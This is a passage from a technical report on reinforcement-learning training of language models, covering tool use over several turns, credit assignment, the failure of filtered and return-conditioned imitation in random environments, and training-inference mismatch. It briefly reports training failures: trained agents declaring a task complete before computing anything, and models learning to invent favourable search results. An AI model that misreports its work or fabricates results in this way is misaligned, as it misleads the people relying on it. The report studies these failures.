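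Training can also reduce the variety of responses to a single problem. In the two-token example, aa and ba are both correct, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If the model has separate parameters for each prefix, a small step along the exact policy gradient, which has no sampling noise, makes aa more likely and ba slightly less likely. The response ba gains probability at its second token but loses more at its first, because most responses that start with b fail.

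The methods that start from prefixes give the clearest evidence against a fixed limit. On GSM8K, AdaBack had higher pass@k than ordinary reinforcement learning, especially at large k. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL's lead grew to 28 points with 64 attempts. In Beliaev's experiment, the success rate reached about 17% on problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. ROVER also stayed ahead of its starting model at 256 attempts, without using any known solutions.

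These results don't show that the starting model was incapable of solving the problems. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so it would eventually write any solution that fits within the length limit. A problem with p = 0.001 has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 512 attempts, and one with p = 0.05 has a 44% chance after 16. PrefixRL's main experiments depended on the starting model eventually solving every training problem. Large values of k can also make a weak model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

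Training should therefore be judged by how much it changes the success rate, not by whether the starting rate was exactly zero. Raising a solution's frequency from once in 5,000 attempts to half of all attempts is valuable even if the starting model could have found it. Ordinary outcome-based training is poor at this because it must first sample one of the rare successes. Starting from prefixes of a solution avoids most of that delay, but someone has to supply the solution or spend compute finding it.

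## Setting up training with tools and several turns

So far, this report has assumed that the model writes all the text after the prompt. Many models now also search the web, run programs or talk with users in the middle of a task, which adds text they did not write to the context. The trainer has to decide how to treat that text, and the environment may no longer be deterministic.

### Where outside text enters

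A run alternates between the model's turns and outside responses. Within a turn nothing changes: each token the model picks joins the prefix. When the model ends any turn but the last, the environment also adds a response o:

next prefix = old prefix + last token + o

The response has some probability P(o | everything so far). Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, work out the advantages for this process. Inside a turn, a token's advantage is still V(s') − V(s). At the turn's last token it becomes

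A = (average of V(s') over the possible responses) − V(s)

The advantages of the tokens in one turn add up to the advantage of the whole turn, treated as a single action. Luck terms can therefore appear only between turns, so a run of eight turns has at most seven, even if it contains thousands of tokens.

### Calculators, files, searches and users

Outside text differs a lot in how predictable it is:

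| Source | Deterministic | Response known in advance | State visible in the text | Easy to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | yes | only by doing the sum | yes | yes |
| File system | mostly | only to someone who can see the files | partly | with a saved copy |
| Live web search | no | no | no | no |
| User | no | no | no | no |

The other two of the five properties don't distinguish these cases. The possible transcripts still form a tree, although the states of the outside world may not, because creating two files in either order leaves the same folder. Whether the reward comes only at the end depends on the task.

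Zhang lists the usual sources of randomness: tool calls time out or hit rate limits, web pages change or differ between visitors, and some programs give different results on different runs.

Even though the file system is deterministic, the model can't always predict its responses. Suppose the model prints a settings file that it has never seen, and debug mode is on in half of the training tasks. Nothing in the transcript indicates whether debug mode is on, so from the model's perspective, each possibility has a probability of one half. Similarly, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes the text adventure game TextWorld as having deterministic rules but revealing only part of its world in each message.

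Restoring a hidden state is also harder than restoring a prefix. Feeding the transcript back to the model restores what it has read, but not the files. If the model deleted a file in its fifth turn, a restart from the third turn will run in a folder where the file is already gone, so the trainer has to save a copy of the folder along with the text.

Hidden state can even make it impossible to work out credit from records. Zhang proves this with a small example. In a concrete version of it, engineers look after servers whose warning light is on half the time. They restart a server exactly when they see the light, and every case ends well, but the log leaves out the light. Restarting may have saved the servers with the light on, and would have done the others no harm. It is also possible that the servers with the light on would have recovered anyway, and that a restart would have broken the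 others. The log is the same in both cases, but the average effect of restarting is +0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second.

A model that trains on its own runs avoids this problem. It chooses its actions from the transcript alone, so given the transcript, its choice is independent of anything the transcript leaves out, and the policy gradient stays unbiased. For the same reason, a critic can use the hidden files as they stood before the model acted, because a baseline computed from them doesn't depend on the action.

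Training a model to imitate a copy that has more information can harm its performance. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a method that gives one copy of a model extra instructions and trains the ordinary copy to match its token probabilities. The trained agents acted as decisively as the informed copy but lacked its information. For example, one agent declared a task complete before computing anything. In the worst case, the trained agents did worse than the untrained model.

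### An example with a search tool

Suppose the model can either answer a question directly, which scores 0.6, or search first. The search returns a useful page with probability 0.6, and the final score is then 0.9. Otherwise the page is misleading and the score is 0.1. Searching is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

which is slightly less than answering directly. The luck term is 0.9 − 0.58 = +0.32 after a useful page and 0.1 − 0.58 = −0.48 after a misleading one. These average to zero, but they add a variance of

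0.6 × 0.32² + 0.4 × 0.48² ≈ 0.154

to the score of every run that searches.

If the model searches half the time, the prompt's value is 0.59, so searching has an advantage of −0.01 and answering directly has an advantage of +0.01. The effect of luck is more than thirty times as large as the difference the model should learn from.

### Masking outside text

Trainers normally mask text that comes from outside the model, meaning they feed it to the model but leave its tokens out of the loss. Su and colleagues write that these tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". Wang and Ammanabrolu also mask them, and assign any reward for a turn to the token that ends that turn.

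The transition terms drop out of the policy gradient because they don't depend on the model's weights. With tools and several turns, these terms include the probabilities of tool outputs and user replies. Only the model's own tokens therefore contribute to the gradient, so the other tokens are masked in the loss.

Suppose a trainer forgets the mask. The update then also contains a term for each response, in which the run's weight multiplies the gradient of the model's predicted probability of that response. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the useful page, and 1 − q the probability it gives to the misleading one. With a baseline of 0.58, the extra term averages

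0.6 × 0.32 ∇log q − 0.4 × 0.48 ∇log(1 − q) = 0.192 ∇[log q − log(1 − q)]

This pushes q upward no matter how high it already is. The model learns to expect a useful page every time, although 40% of pages are misleading, and this doesn't help it choose better actions. In a real run, the search engine supplies the page regardless of what the model predicts. But the same weights also produce the model's queries and reasoning, so those can get worse too. For example, the model may start to invent favourable search results.

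Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this. It leaves the average gradient unchanged only for tokens that the model sampled from its own probabilities, and the model did not sample the text of the search engine's pages. Changing the baseline therefore changes the average of the extra term.

The mask must also cover probability ratios. Transition probabilities cancel there, so the ratio for a turn or a whole run should be the product of the ratios for the model's own tokens only. (Training a model to predict tool outputs can be a reasonable separate goal, but then the weights should not depend on whether the run scored well.)

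### Group averages and shared seeds

*SeeUPO* includes a proof that weighting by the score minus the group average gives the correct gradient for large groups, if the runs are independent and there is no discount. The proof allows random transitions, but they make the gradient estimate less precise.

In the search example, the expected score changes at a rate of −0.02 as the model becomes more likely to search. With the exact average of 0.59 as the baseline, one run gives an estimate of +0.62 after a useful page, −0.98 after a misleading page and −0.02 after a direct answer. These average to −0.02, but with a variance of about 0.31. It takes about 770 runs to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. If every search scored exactly 0.58, a single run would be enough. (As in the two-token example, that perfect estimate depends on the even split between the two choices.)

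Luck in which page the tool returns also affects the weights of tokens in later turns. With a group average as the baseline, every token after a useful page gets a weight of +0.31, even if the model only copies out the answer.

A trainer who controls the tool could give every run in a group the same random seed, so that all searches in the group return the same page. The estimate is +0.3 in a lucky group and −0.5 in an unlucky one. If each group gets a new seed, the estimate still averages −0.02 across groups. But its variance is 0.154 per group, and adding runs to the group does not reduce it. With independent pages and eight runs, the variance is about 0.04.

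Sharing a seed makes things worse here because the luck affects only the runs that search. Sharing would help if the luck moved all the scores in a group together. For example, if every run in a group faces a simulated user whose bad mood takes 0.2 off the score, subtracting the group average removes the effect. The same is true of hidden files, so it makes sense to start every run in a group from the same folder.

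Zhang's general rule is that sharing randomness between runs may change the variance of a comparison but not its average, as long as each run still follows the intended distribution. Giving a prompt the same seed every time it comes up breaks that condition. Over several passes through the data, the model could learn which prompts get a useful page from a search, and search only on those.

### One credit per turn

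The turn is a natural unit of action because the environment responds only to complete turns. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts PPO to treat each turn as one action. Its critic estimates the value once per turn, at the last token before the model starts writing. With no discount and λ = 0, the credit for a turn is the value at the start of the next turn minus the value at the start of this one. For the last turn, the final score replaces the next value. Every token in a turn gets the same credit, and clipping applies to the turn as a whole.

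In the search example, an exact critic would give the search turn a credit of +0.31 after a useful page and −0.49 after a misleading one, so that turn's credit still depends on which page happened to come back. But the critic keeps this luck out of the next turn's credit. That turn starts from a value of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the page, and gets zero credit if the score turns out as expected.

Counting turns instead of tokens also makes it practical to set λ and the discount factor below 1. Li and colleagues found that both had to be 1 for token-level PPO, while λ = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99 worked well per turn. With λ = 0.9, the final score of a ten-turn run still has a weight of about 0.39 in the credit for the first turn, before the small reduction from discounting.

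They tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The table gives the average reward:

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
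| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Sokoban is where GRPO crashed with both models and where Turn-PPO had its largest lead over token-level PPO. A given move in a given Sokoban position always has the same effect, so these results can't be explained by the variance that changing environments add, which Li and colleagues partly blame for GRPO's crashes. Their other explanation, that GRPO gives every turn equal credit, fits better. Turn-PPO also clipped far more of its updates, which may have kept it stable. On WebShop, its gains over token-level PPO were only 0.01 to 0.03.

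### Credit within the turn

Giving a whole turn one credit throws away the differences between its tokens. Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), the method that Ren and colleagues propose, puts them back in three steps:

1. Compute a credit for each turn from the critic's values at the turn boundaries, with λ = 0.8 per turn.
2. Compute a local credit for each token from the critic's values inside the turn, with λ = 0.95 per token. Subtract the turn's average local credit, so that the mean over the turn stays equal to the turn's credit.
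3. Weight each token's gradient by its own credit and by the probability ratio of the complete turn.

The design is based on a measurement from 2,048 runs of one search agent, in which a median of 89.5% of the variance in the critic's values within a run lay between turns. This is weak evidence that values jump when a response arrives. The runs averaged eight turns, and a value that took random steps of equal size at every token, with no jumps, would already have about 87.5% of its variance between eight turns of equal length. The two runs that Ren and colleagues plot are more persuasive, because the values stay fairly level within turns and change sharply between them.

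These are the percentages of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at the first attempt. BrowseComp-Plus and GAIA test research with tools, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 | 8.5 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| MPO, one credit per turn | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| MPO, token-level ratios | 45.7 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| MPO | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |

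Turn-level credit alone beat PPO by only 0.7 to 2.5 points. On BrowseComp-Plus, most of MPO's lead came from adding token-level credit back. These results support combining the two levels of credit more than treating a turn as a single action.

Ren and colleagues trained once per setting and report the best checkpoint from each run. Changing λ from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.7 points, so small gaps in the table may not reflect real differences. The gap between methods with and without a critic was much larger on Automation Bench, where GRPO, which has no critic, solved 4.3% of tasks, PPO 11.7% and MPO 13.3%.

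### What SeeUPO's guarantee assumes

*SeeUPO* works at the turn level without a critic. It treats each turn of a run as if a different agent on a team had written it, and gives the whole team the score minus the group average. It then updates the turns in reverse order. The weight for an earlier turn includes the probability ratios of the later turns, so its update accounts for what the updated model will do in those turns.

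The paper proves that this procedure converges to the best possible policy under several assumptions. The advantages must be accurate, and each turn must have its own policy, although in practice all turns share one network. The reward must be bounded and depend only on the prompt and the model's own turns. Each turn's policy must see only the prompt and the earlier turns, with no outside responses.

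The last two assumptions amount to a deterministic environment. If the prompt and the model's turns determine every response, listing the responses separately adds no information. If a search engine's results are random, a good policy might search again after a misleading page, but the theorem's policies cannot express that rule. The result may well extend to random responses, since working backwards still makes sense if each policy can condition on them. The published proof doesn't cover that case, even though the paper describes multi-turn transitions as non-deterministic.

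The experiments used AppWorld, a simulated set of phone-style apps, and the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark. Qwen3-14B solved an average of 60.8% of tasks across the two when trained with SeeUPO, compared with 42.4% with GRPO, 39.4% with PPO and 39.3% with GSPO. Each SeeUPO training step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step.

The theorem explains only part of this. Updating the turns in their natural order, which loses the guarantee of reaching the best policy, still gave 55.2%. Dividing the advantages by each group's standard deviation also breaks the guarantee, but it gave 60.3%, compared with 47.1% for raw advantages, which are consistent with the theory.

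### Branching from the middle of a run

Here too, the trainer can use restarts to assign credit to individual turns, if it can restore the environment. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build trees in which each node is one full step: the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's response. They start several independent runs, pick random steps in them, and continue from each with new samples. On average, a branch requires about half as much sampling as a full run, so two initial runs with two branches each give six complete runs for about the same amount of sampling as four independent runs.

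Each run's weight is the sum of two normalised scores, one relative to the other runs in its tree and one relative to all runs for the prompt. With Qwen2.5-3B, the method did better than independent runs while using a quarter of the budget.

Search was the only tool in these experiments. A search doesn't change anything that later searches depend on, so feeding the transcript back to the model is enough to continue the run. An agent that edits files or sends messages would need a saved copy of the environment at every possible branching point.

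These trees branch after the tool's response, so all the runs below a node share the same response. Ten runs that continue from one useful page show a lot about what the model does with a useful page, but they sample the search engine only once. To judge the decision to search, the trainer has to go back to the point before the response and run the search again.

Restarting from an intermediate step is impossible or impractical in many environments. Zhang describes several alternatives. AgentPRM trains a critic by bootstrapping instead of restarting from every step, and reports eight times the sample efficiency of the restart-based approach. HCAPO uses a language model after the run ends to predict how other actions would have turned out. This takes little compute, but it measures the language model's predictions and not the environment's behaviour.

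Of the 42 methods the survey examines in full, 24 explicitly address transitions that the text alone doesn't determine, 19 address limited replay, and 10 address hidden state. The 42 are not a random sample, and 15 are for single-answer reasoning, so the counts are weak evidence of how often these problems occur in practice.

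## Results that fail when the environment is random

Random tool responses make the policy gradient noisier but leave it correct on average. Other results for plain text generation can be wrong in a random environment, even with unlimited data. Most of them fail because they treat a lucky outcome as evidence of a good decision.

### Imitating the best outcomes

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its best-scoring responses. This is safe for plain text because a repeated response gets the same score if the grader is consistent.

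In the search example, a direct answer scores 0.6, while a search scores 0.9 if it finds a useful page (60% of the time) and 0.1 otherwise. If the trainer keeps only runs that score above 0.6, every run it keeps is a search. A model that imitates these runs always searches and averages 0.58, slightly less than the 0.6 it would get by answering directly. If only 10% of pages were useful, searching would average 0.18, but the trainer would still keep only searches.

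Some methods keep all the runs instead. They train a model to predict each action from the state and the run's final score, then give it a high score as the target. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is a well-known example. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails in a small gambling task. A safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles also pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The data contain every action equally often, so among the runs that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A model that imitates those runs averages

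2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

even though the safe action guarantees 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that imitation reliably reaches a target only if knowing that a run reached the target doesn't help predict the environment's responses. Plain text always meets this condition because each token leads to only one prefix.

The proposed remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that carry no information about the environment's luck, then replaces each run's score with its group's average. In the gambling task, a group could contain all the runs that took the same action, so a winning gamble would count as −2.5.

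Conditioning on the score earned −0.02 on the gambling task, while ESPER earned the maximum of 1. On a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game where new tiles appear at random, conditioning on the score succeeded 57% of the time and ESPER 81%. Conservative Q-Learning, which learns Q-values from recorded data, also earned 1 on the gambling task and succeeded 70% of the time on 2048. Increasing the 2048 data twentyfold did not improve conditioning on the score. For a third test, Connect Four, the paper gives conflicting results for conditioning on the score, with an average of 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text.

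### How close to deterministic is close enough?

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a bound for methods that condition on the score. Let ε be the largest probability, for any state and action, that the environment departs from its usual response. Let α be the share of runs in the data that reach the target score, and H the number of steps. With unlimited data, the model's average score falls short of the target by at most

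ε(1/α + 2)H²

For plain text, ε is zero, so the model reaches the target exactly. In the two-token example, the successful responses are aa and ba. A model that imitates them perfectly always ends with a, so one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 100%.

The bound grows quickly with ε. With eight turns, a 1% chance of an unusual response at each turn, and half of the runs reaching the target, the bound is 2.56, which exceeds the full range of a score between 0 and 1. This is a worst-case bound, and it is loose for outcome rewards because the formula allows a reward of up to 1 at every step.

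Besides determinism, the bound requires the data to contain runs that reach the target. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' deterministic tests, an agent had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. The data came from a random walk that rarely got a positive score, and the methods that condition on the score never learned to get one.

These methods also can't generally join the good beginning of one run to the good ending of another. This limitation doesn't matter in text generation, because two responses that diverge never reach the same state again.

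### When filtering on success still works

If the score is 0 or 1 and the model makes a single decision, filtering multiplies each action's probability by its success rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An action that succeeds 60% of the time therefore becomes more likely relative to one that succeeds 50% of the time, even if every success involves luck.

One round of imitating successes may not make the better action the more common one. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes. A model that imitates the successes chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 90% if it always chose the good action.

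Sampling again from the improved model solves this. The model chooses the good action 90% of the time after a second round of filtering and about 99% of the time after a third. Filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples is a policy gradient method, so it doesn't need a deterministic environment.

When a task involves several decisions, an action's success rate also depends on what the current model does next. Filtering may therefore favour the wrong first action until the later choices improve. This can also happen in plain text generation, where the environment is deterministic.

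Filtering is riskier when scores are graded and the trainer uses a cutoff, because the model then learns to maximize its chance of passing the cutoff instead of its average score. In the search example, searching passes a cutoff of 0.6 more than half the time and answering directly never does, so further rounds of filtering reinforce the mistaken preference for searching.

### The optimistic backup

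Control as inference has a similar problem. It keeps only the reference model's responses that an imaginary judge approves, and the soft value is β times the logarithm of the probability of approval, plus a constant.

If the model searches, the approval probability is an average over the pages that might come back. With no reward at that step, the value of searching is therefore

Q(s, a) = β log E[ exp(V(s')/β) ]

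With β = 0.1, this is

0.1 × log(0.6e⁹ + 0.4e¹) ≈ 0.85

compared with 0.6 for answering directly. If the reference model searches half the time, 92% of the approved runs contain a search, although searching is slightly worse on average.

Levine calls these Q-values optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate the average even when bad outcomes are likely. The value of searching is 0.65 at β = 1 and approaches 0.9, the score with a useful page, as β approaches zero. With β = 0.05, even a tool that returns a useful page only 1% of the time would have a value of 0.67, although its true average is 0.11.

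Nearly all the approved searches returned a useful page. Conditioning on approval therefore changes the probabilities of both the model's choices and the pages returned, as if the model had some control over the search engine.

Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy change. Among the policies that remain, it picks the one whose runs are closest to the approved runs, as measured by KL divergence. This is the variational inference mentioned earlier. The value of searching becomes the ordinary average:

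Q(s, a) = E[ V(s') ] = 0.58

The best policy then searches 45% of the time. In a deterministic environment the two formulas agree, because there is only one V(s') to average.

Policy gradient training with a reference-model penalty optimizes the corrected objective, because the real tool supplies the pages. The optimistic objective arises if a trainer samples runs from the reference model, weights each by exp(R/β) and trains the model to imitate them. The same optimism affects Kimi k1.5's estimate of a prompt's value. In the search example, that estimate would approach 0.79 if the runs came from the reference model, while the correct soft value is 0.59.

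### What log-ratios still measure

In plain text generation, β times the sum of the optimal model's log-ratios over a response equals the response's score minus the prompt's soft value. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) works out what remains of this result when the environment is random.

Each token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, still equals its advantage under the optimal policy, because Q* already averages over the possible responses. The sum changes, however, because the next turn starts from the response that actually arrived. With an outcome reward R, the result is

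∑ β log(π*/π_ref) = R − V*(prompt) − (sum of the luck terms)

In the search example with β = 0.1 and a reference model that searches half the time, the numbers are:

| Run | Score | Score minus prompt's value | Sum of log-ratios × β | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.6 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Search, useful page | 0.9 | +0.31 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| Search, misleading page | 0.1 | −0.49 | −0.01 | −0.48 |

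Both searches have the same log-ratio, because the model made the same choice in each. (Oh and colleagues write the leftover terms in another form and state that they vanish when transitions are deterministic. In fact the prompt's value remains, but it is the same for every response to that prompt.)

DPO compares two runs for the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels. When the runs use tools, the luck terms from the tools' random outputs don't cancel. DPO's loss leaves these terms out, so it attributes the whole difference in score to the model's tokens.

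Suppose labellers always prefer the run with the higher score, and the model makes no further choices after the page arrives. A search beats a direct answer in 60% of comparisons. With β = 0.1 and the same reference model, the policy that best fits these preferences searches 98% of the time, although direct answers score higher on average.

The model also writes text after the page arrives. If both runs in a pair contain the same search, the probability of that search cancels out of the DPO loss. DPO then raises the probability of what the model wrote after the useful page and lowers the probability of what it wrote after the misleading one, even if the model made the best possible use of both pages. Comparing two continuations from the same page avoids this problem, as long as no further random responses follow. The trainer can judge the decision to search by comparing average scores over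 many searches.

### Progress advantage

Because each log-ratio is still an advantage, Oh and colleagues use log-ratios to score the steps of AI agents without training a reward model. This score, which they call "progress advantage", requires only a model trained with reinforcement learning and an earlier version of that model as the reference.

They first used it to choose the best of eight runs on four benchmarks: BFCL v4 (function calling), WebShop (online shopping), AgentDojo (general tasks with tools) and the airline part of τ²-bench (customer service). The table gives average success rates in percent:

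| Method of choosing | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight runs | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best competing score | 33.6 | 55.8 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Progress advantage beat the best competing score by 5.2 and 6.3 percentage points, or 15.5% and 11.3% in relative terms, with most of the gains coming from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCL, it only matched a single run in which the model always chose its most likely token, and on AgentDojo it did 3 to 5 points worse than such a run.

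Oh and colleagues also used AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well progress advantage predicts whether a run succeeds. Across four models, its AUC was 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read and judged each run, scored 0.52 to 0.73 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.90 on retail tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so small differences there mean little.

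In a controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, a deterministic box-pushing puzzle, and on FrozenLake, a grid game where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. They used progress advantage to choose one of 128 runs for each of 64 starting positions. On Sokoban, with the true reference model, it chose a successful run every time. On FrozenLake, it did better than random choice but far worse than a perfect choice would have.

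The theory predicts this gap. Perfect selection among FrozenLake runs favors those where the agent happened not to slip, but a log-ratio measures only the agent's decisions. Progress advantage should therefore predict outcomes less well in random environments, though it may still be a good way to judge decisions.

The choice of reference model also matters. On Sokoban, using the original base model instead of the true reference improved on random choice by only 4.1 points. Developers rarely release their exact reference models, so the benchmark tests had to use publicly available earlier versions. Oh and colleagues also chose a separate rule for combining token scores on each task, although a single rule for all tasks still beat the competing scores.

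The argument that the theory also covers models trained with clipping and no reference-model penalty is less convincing. Clipping discourages large changes from the model that generated the latest batch, so after thousands of updates the trained model can still be far from its original reference. Even if it stayed close, that wouldn't make a log-ratio equal an advantage. For such models, the benchmark results are better evidence than the theorem.

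### Choosing by a random policy's values

By ROVER's theorem, always choosing the token with the highest value under a uniformly random policy is optimal if transitions are deterministic and the final score is 0 or 1. He et al. acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may not hold when the model uses tools.

The theorem fails in a small example where the model first chooses between two branches. On the first branch, it then chooses between a correct continuation and a wrong one. On the second, a tool produces a correct result 60% of the time, whatever the model does. A random policy succeeds 50% of the time on the first branch and 60% on the second, so following the rule means taking the second. The best policy takes the first branch, picks the correct continuation and succeeds every time.

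The second branch has a positive value, which would be enough in a deterministic environment, but in this random one it can never do better than 60%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can correct the mistake by updating its values as the policy improves. Once the model learns the correct continuation, the first branch's value rises from 0.5 to 1 and exceeds the second's. The values of a fixed random policy never change, so the rule would keep choosing the second branch. The practical ROVER algorithm samples from the current model, so it may not make the same mistake. However, He and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and science questions, without tools.

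## Checking a training run for hidden randomness

Even a run without tools can depart from the deterministic MDP. The theory assumes that the trainer has the exact prefix the model received, the probabilities it sampled from and the correct score for the response. Any of these can be wrong without the software raising an error. A falling reward curve looks much the same whatever the cause, so each cause needs its own test.

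### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that, even with the same weights, the two engines can give the same token very different probabilities, in some cases 1 in one and 0 in the other.

The transitions are still deterministic, but the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer is updating.

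Much of the disagreement comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this makes inference hard to repeat. An engine that processes exactly the same batch twice gets the same result. But the number of requests in a batch affects how the engine splits up its sums, so a response can depend on how busy the server is.

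According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different responses, even though the model always chose its most likely token. With arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test, those routines took 42 seconds instead of 26.

A repeatable sampler can still compute different token probabilities than the trainer does. Running the sampler twice won't reveal this mismatch, because the error is consistent rather than random.

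The number format affects the size of the gap. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.008. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but its steps are eight times finer and its range is much smaller. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that switching to FP16 made the gap over whole responses about 24 times smaller. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve in 20–80% of attempts. GRPO with BF16 peaked at 73% or 84% training accuracy, depending on the software, and then collapsed, while training accuracy with FP16 reached about 99%.

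### How much the gap matters

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest test of how differences between the trainer's and the inference engine's probabilities affect stability. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine that matches the trainer's probabilities exactly, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run reached a reward of 0.534.

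In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the estimated KL divergence, a common warning sign, stayed almost flat while the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. The estimate compared two versions of the trainer's policy, so it left out the sampler's probabilities. A useful monitor has to compare the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's. Qi and colleagues found that the gap between the two grew before every collapse they observed.

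Matching the engines exactly used to be very slow. In vLLM's 2025 demonstration, *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, it raised the reward over 100 steps but made training 2.4 times slower. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cut the extra time to 25% but found no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. Fifty steps may be too few, since the large vLLM run in the VeXact comparison was still improving at that point. But some runs fail much sooner. Jiang cites one by the company Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20, while a run with matching engines remained stable.

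### Correcting the gap with weights

If the engines can't match, the trainer can weight each token by

w = π_train(a | s) / π_sample(a | s)

where both probabilities come from the weights that wrote the response. Truncated importance sampling, the correction that Yao and colleagues proposed, multiplies the token's update by min(w, C), where the cap C might be 2 or 3.

The alternative is to multiply the weights of all the tokens in a response. This is unbiased, but small gaps in log-probability add up. The table shows the effect of three gap sizes, assuming that the gaps are independent and normally distributed and that a response has 1,000 tokens. The effective sample size is 1 / E[(w / E[w])²], roughly the share of the data that still counts after weighting.

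| Typical gap per token | Typical factor for the whole response | Effective sample size, whole-response weights | Effective sample size, token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 2.6 | 41% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 24 | under 0.01% | 99% |

Real gaps have more extreme values than this example assumes. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the token weight as

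w = p + (1 − p)D

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and D is the ratio of the two engines' odds. In one mixture-of-experts model, D averaged 7.07 but its square averaged 9.2 million, because the engines disagreed sharply on a few tokens. Uncapped weights would make the gradient extremely noisy.

The formula also shows that a fixed cap has a weakness, because it mostly affects tokens the model was unsure of. If D is 3, the weight is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as p rises. It gave the highest average accuracy on three models among the methods they compared.

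Because of the gap, subtracting a constant baseline from the reward also changes the average gradient. In the two-token example, suppose the trainer assigns the first token, a, a probability of 0.5, but the sampler chooses it 52% of the time. The derivative of the log-probability is +2 for a and −2 for b, so it averages 0.08 instead of 0. Score centering, which Han and Hu use to correct clipping, can also remove this error.

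The right correction depends on the source of the gap. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested a sampler that used 8-bit numbers and another that kept the starting weights throughout training. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown for 40 steps. Its accuracy started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with a matching, up-to-date sampler. The table gives accuracy in percent with the faulty samplers:

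| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Capped token weights | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The 8-bit sampler's error stayed near 0.02 per token in log-probability, so it biased every update by about the same amount. The outdated sampler's error grew as the trainer's weights moved away from the sampler's, and each biased update made the next error larger. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, weighting stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below one half. Li and colleagues recommend copying the current weights to the sampler at that point. These were short runs on small models, so the threshold may not carry over to larger ones.

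### Text that changes between turns

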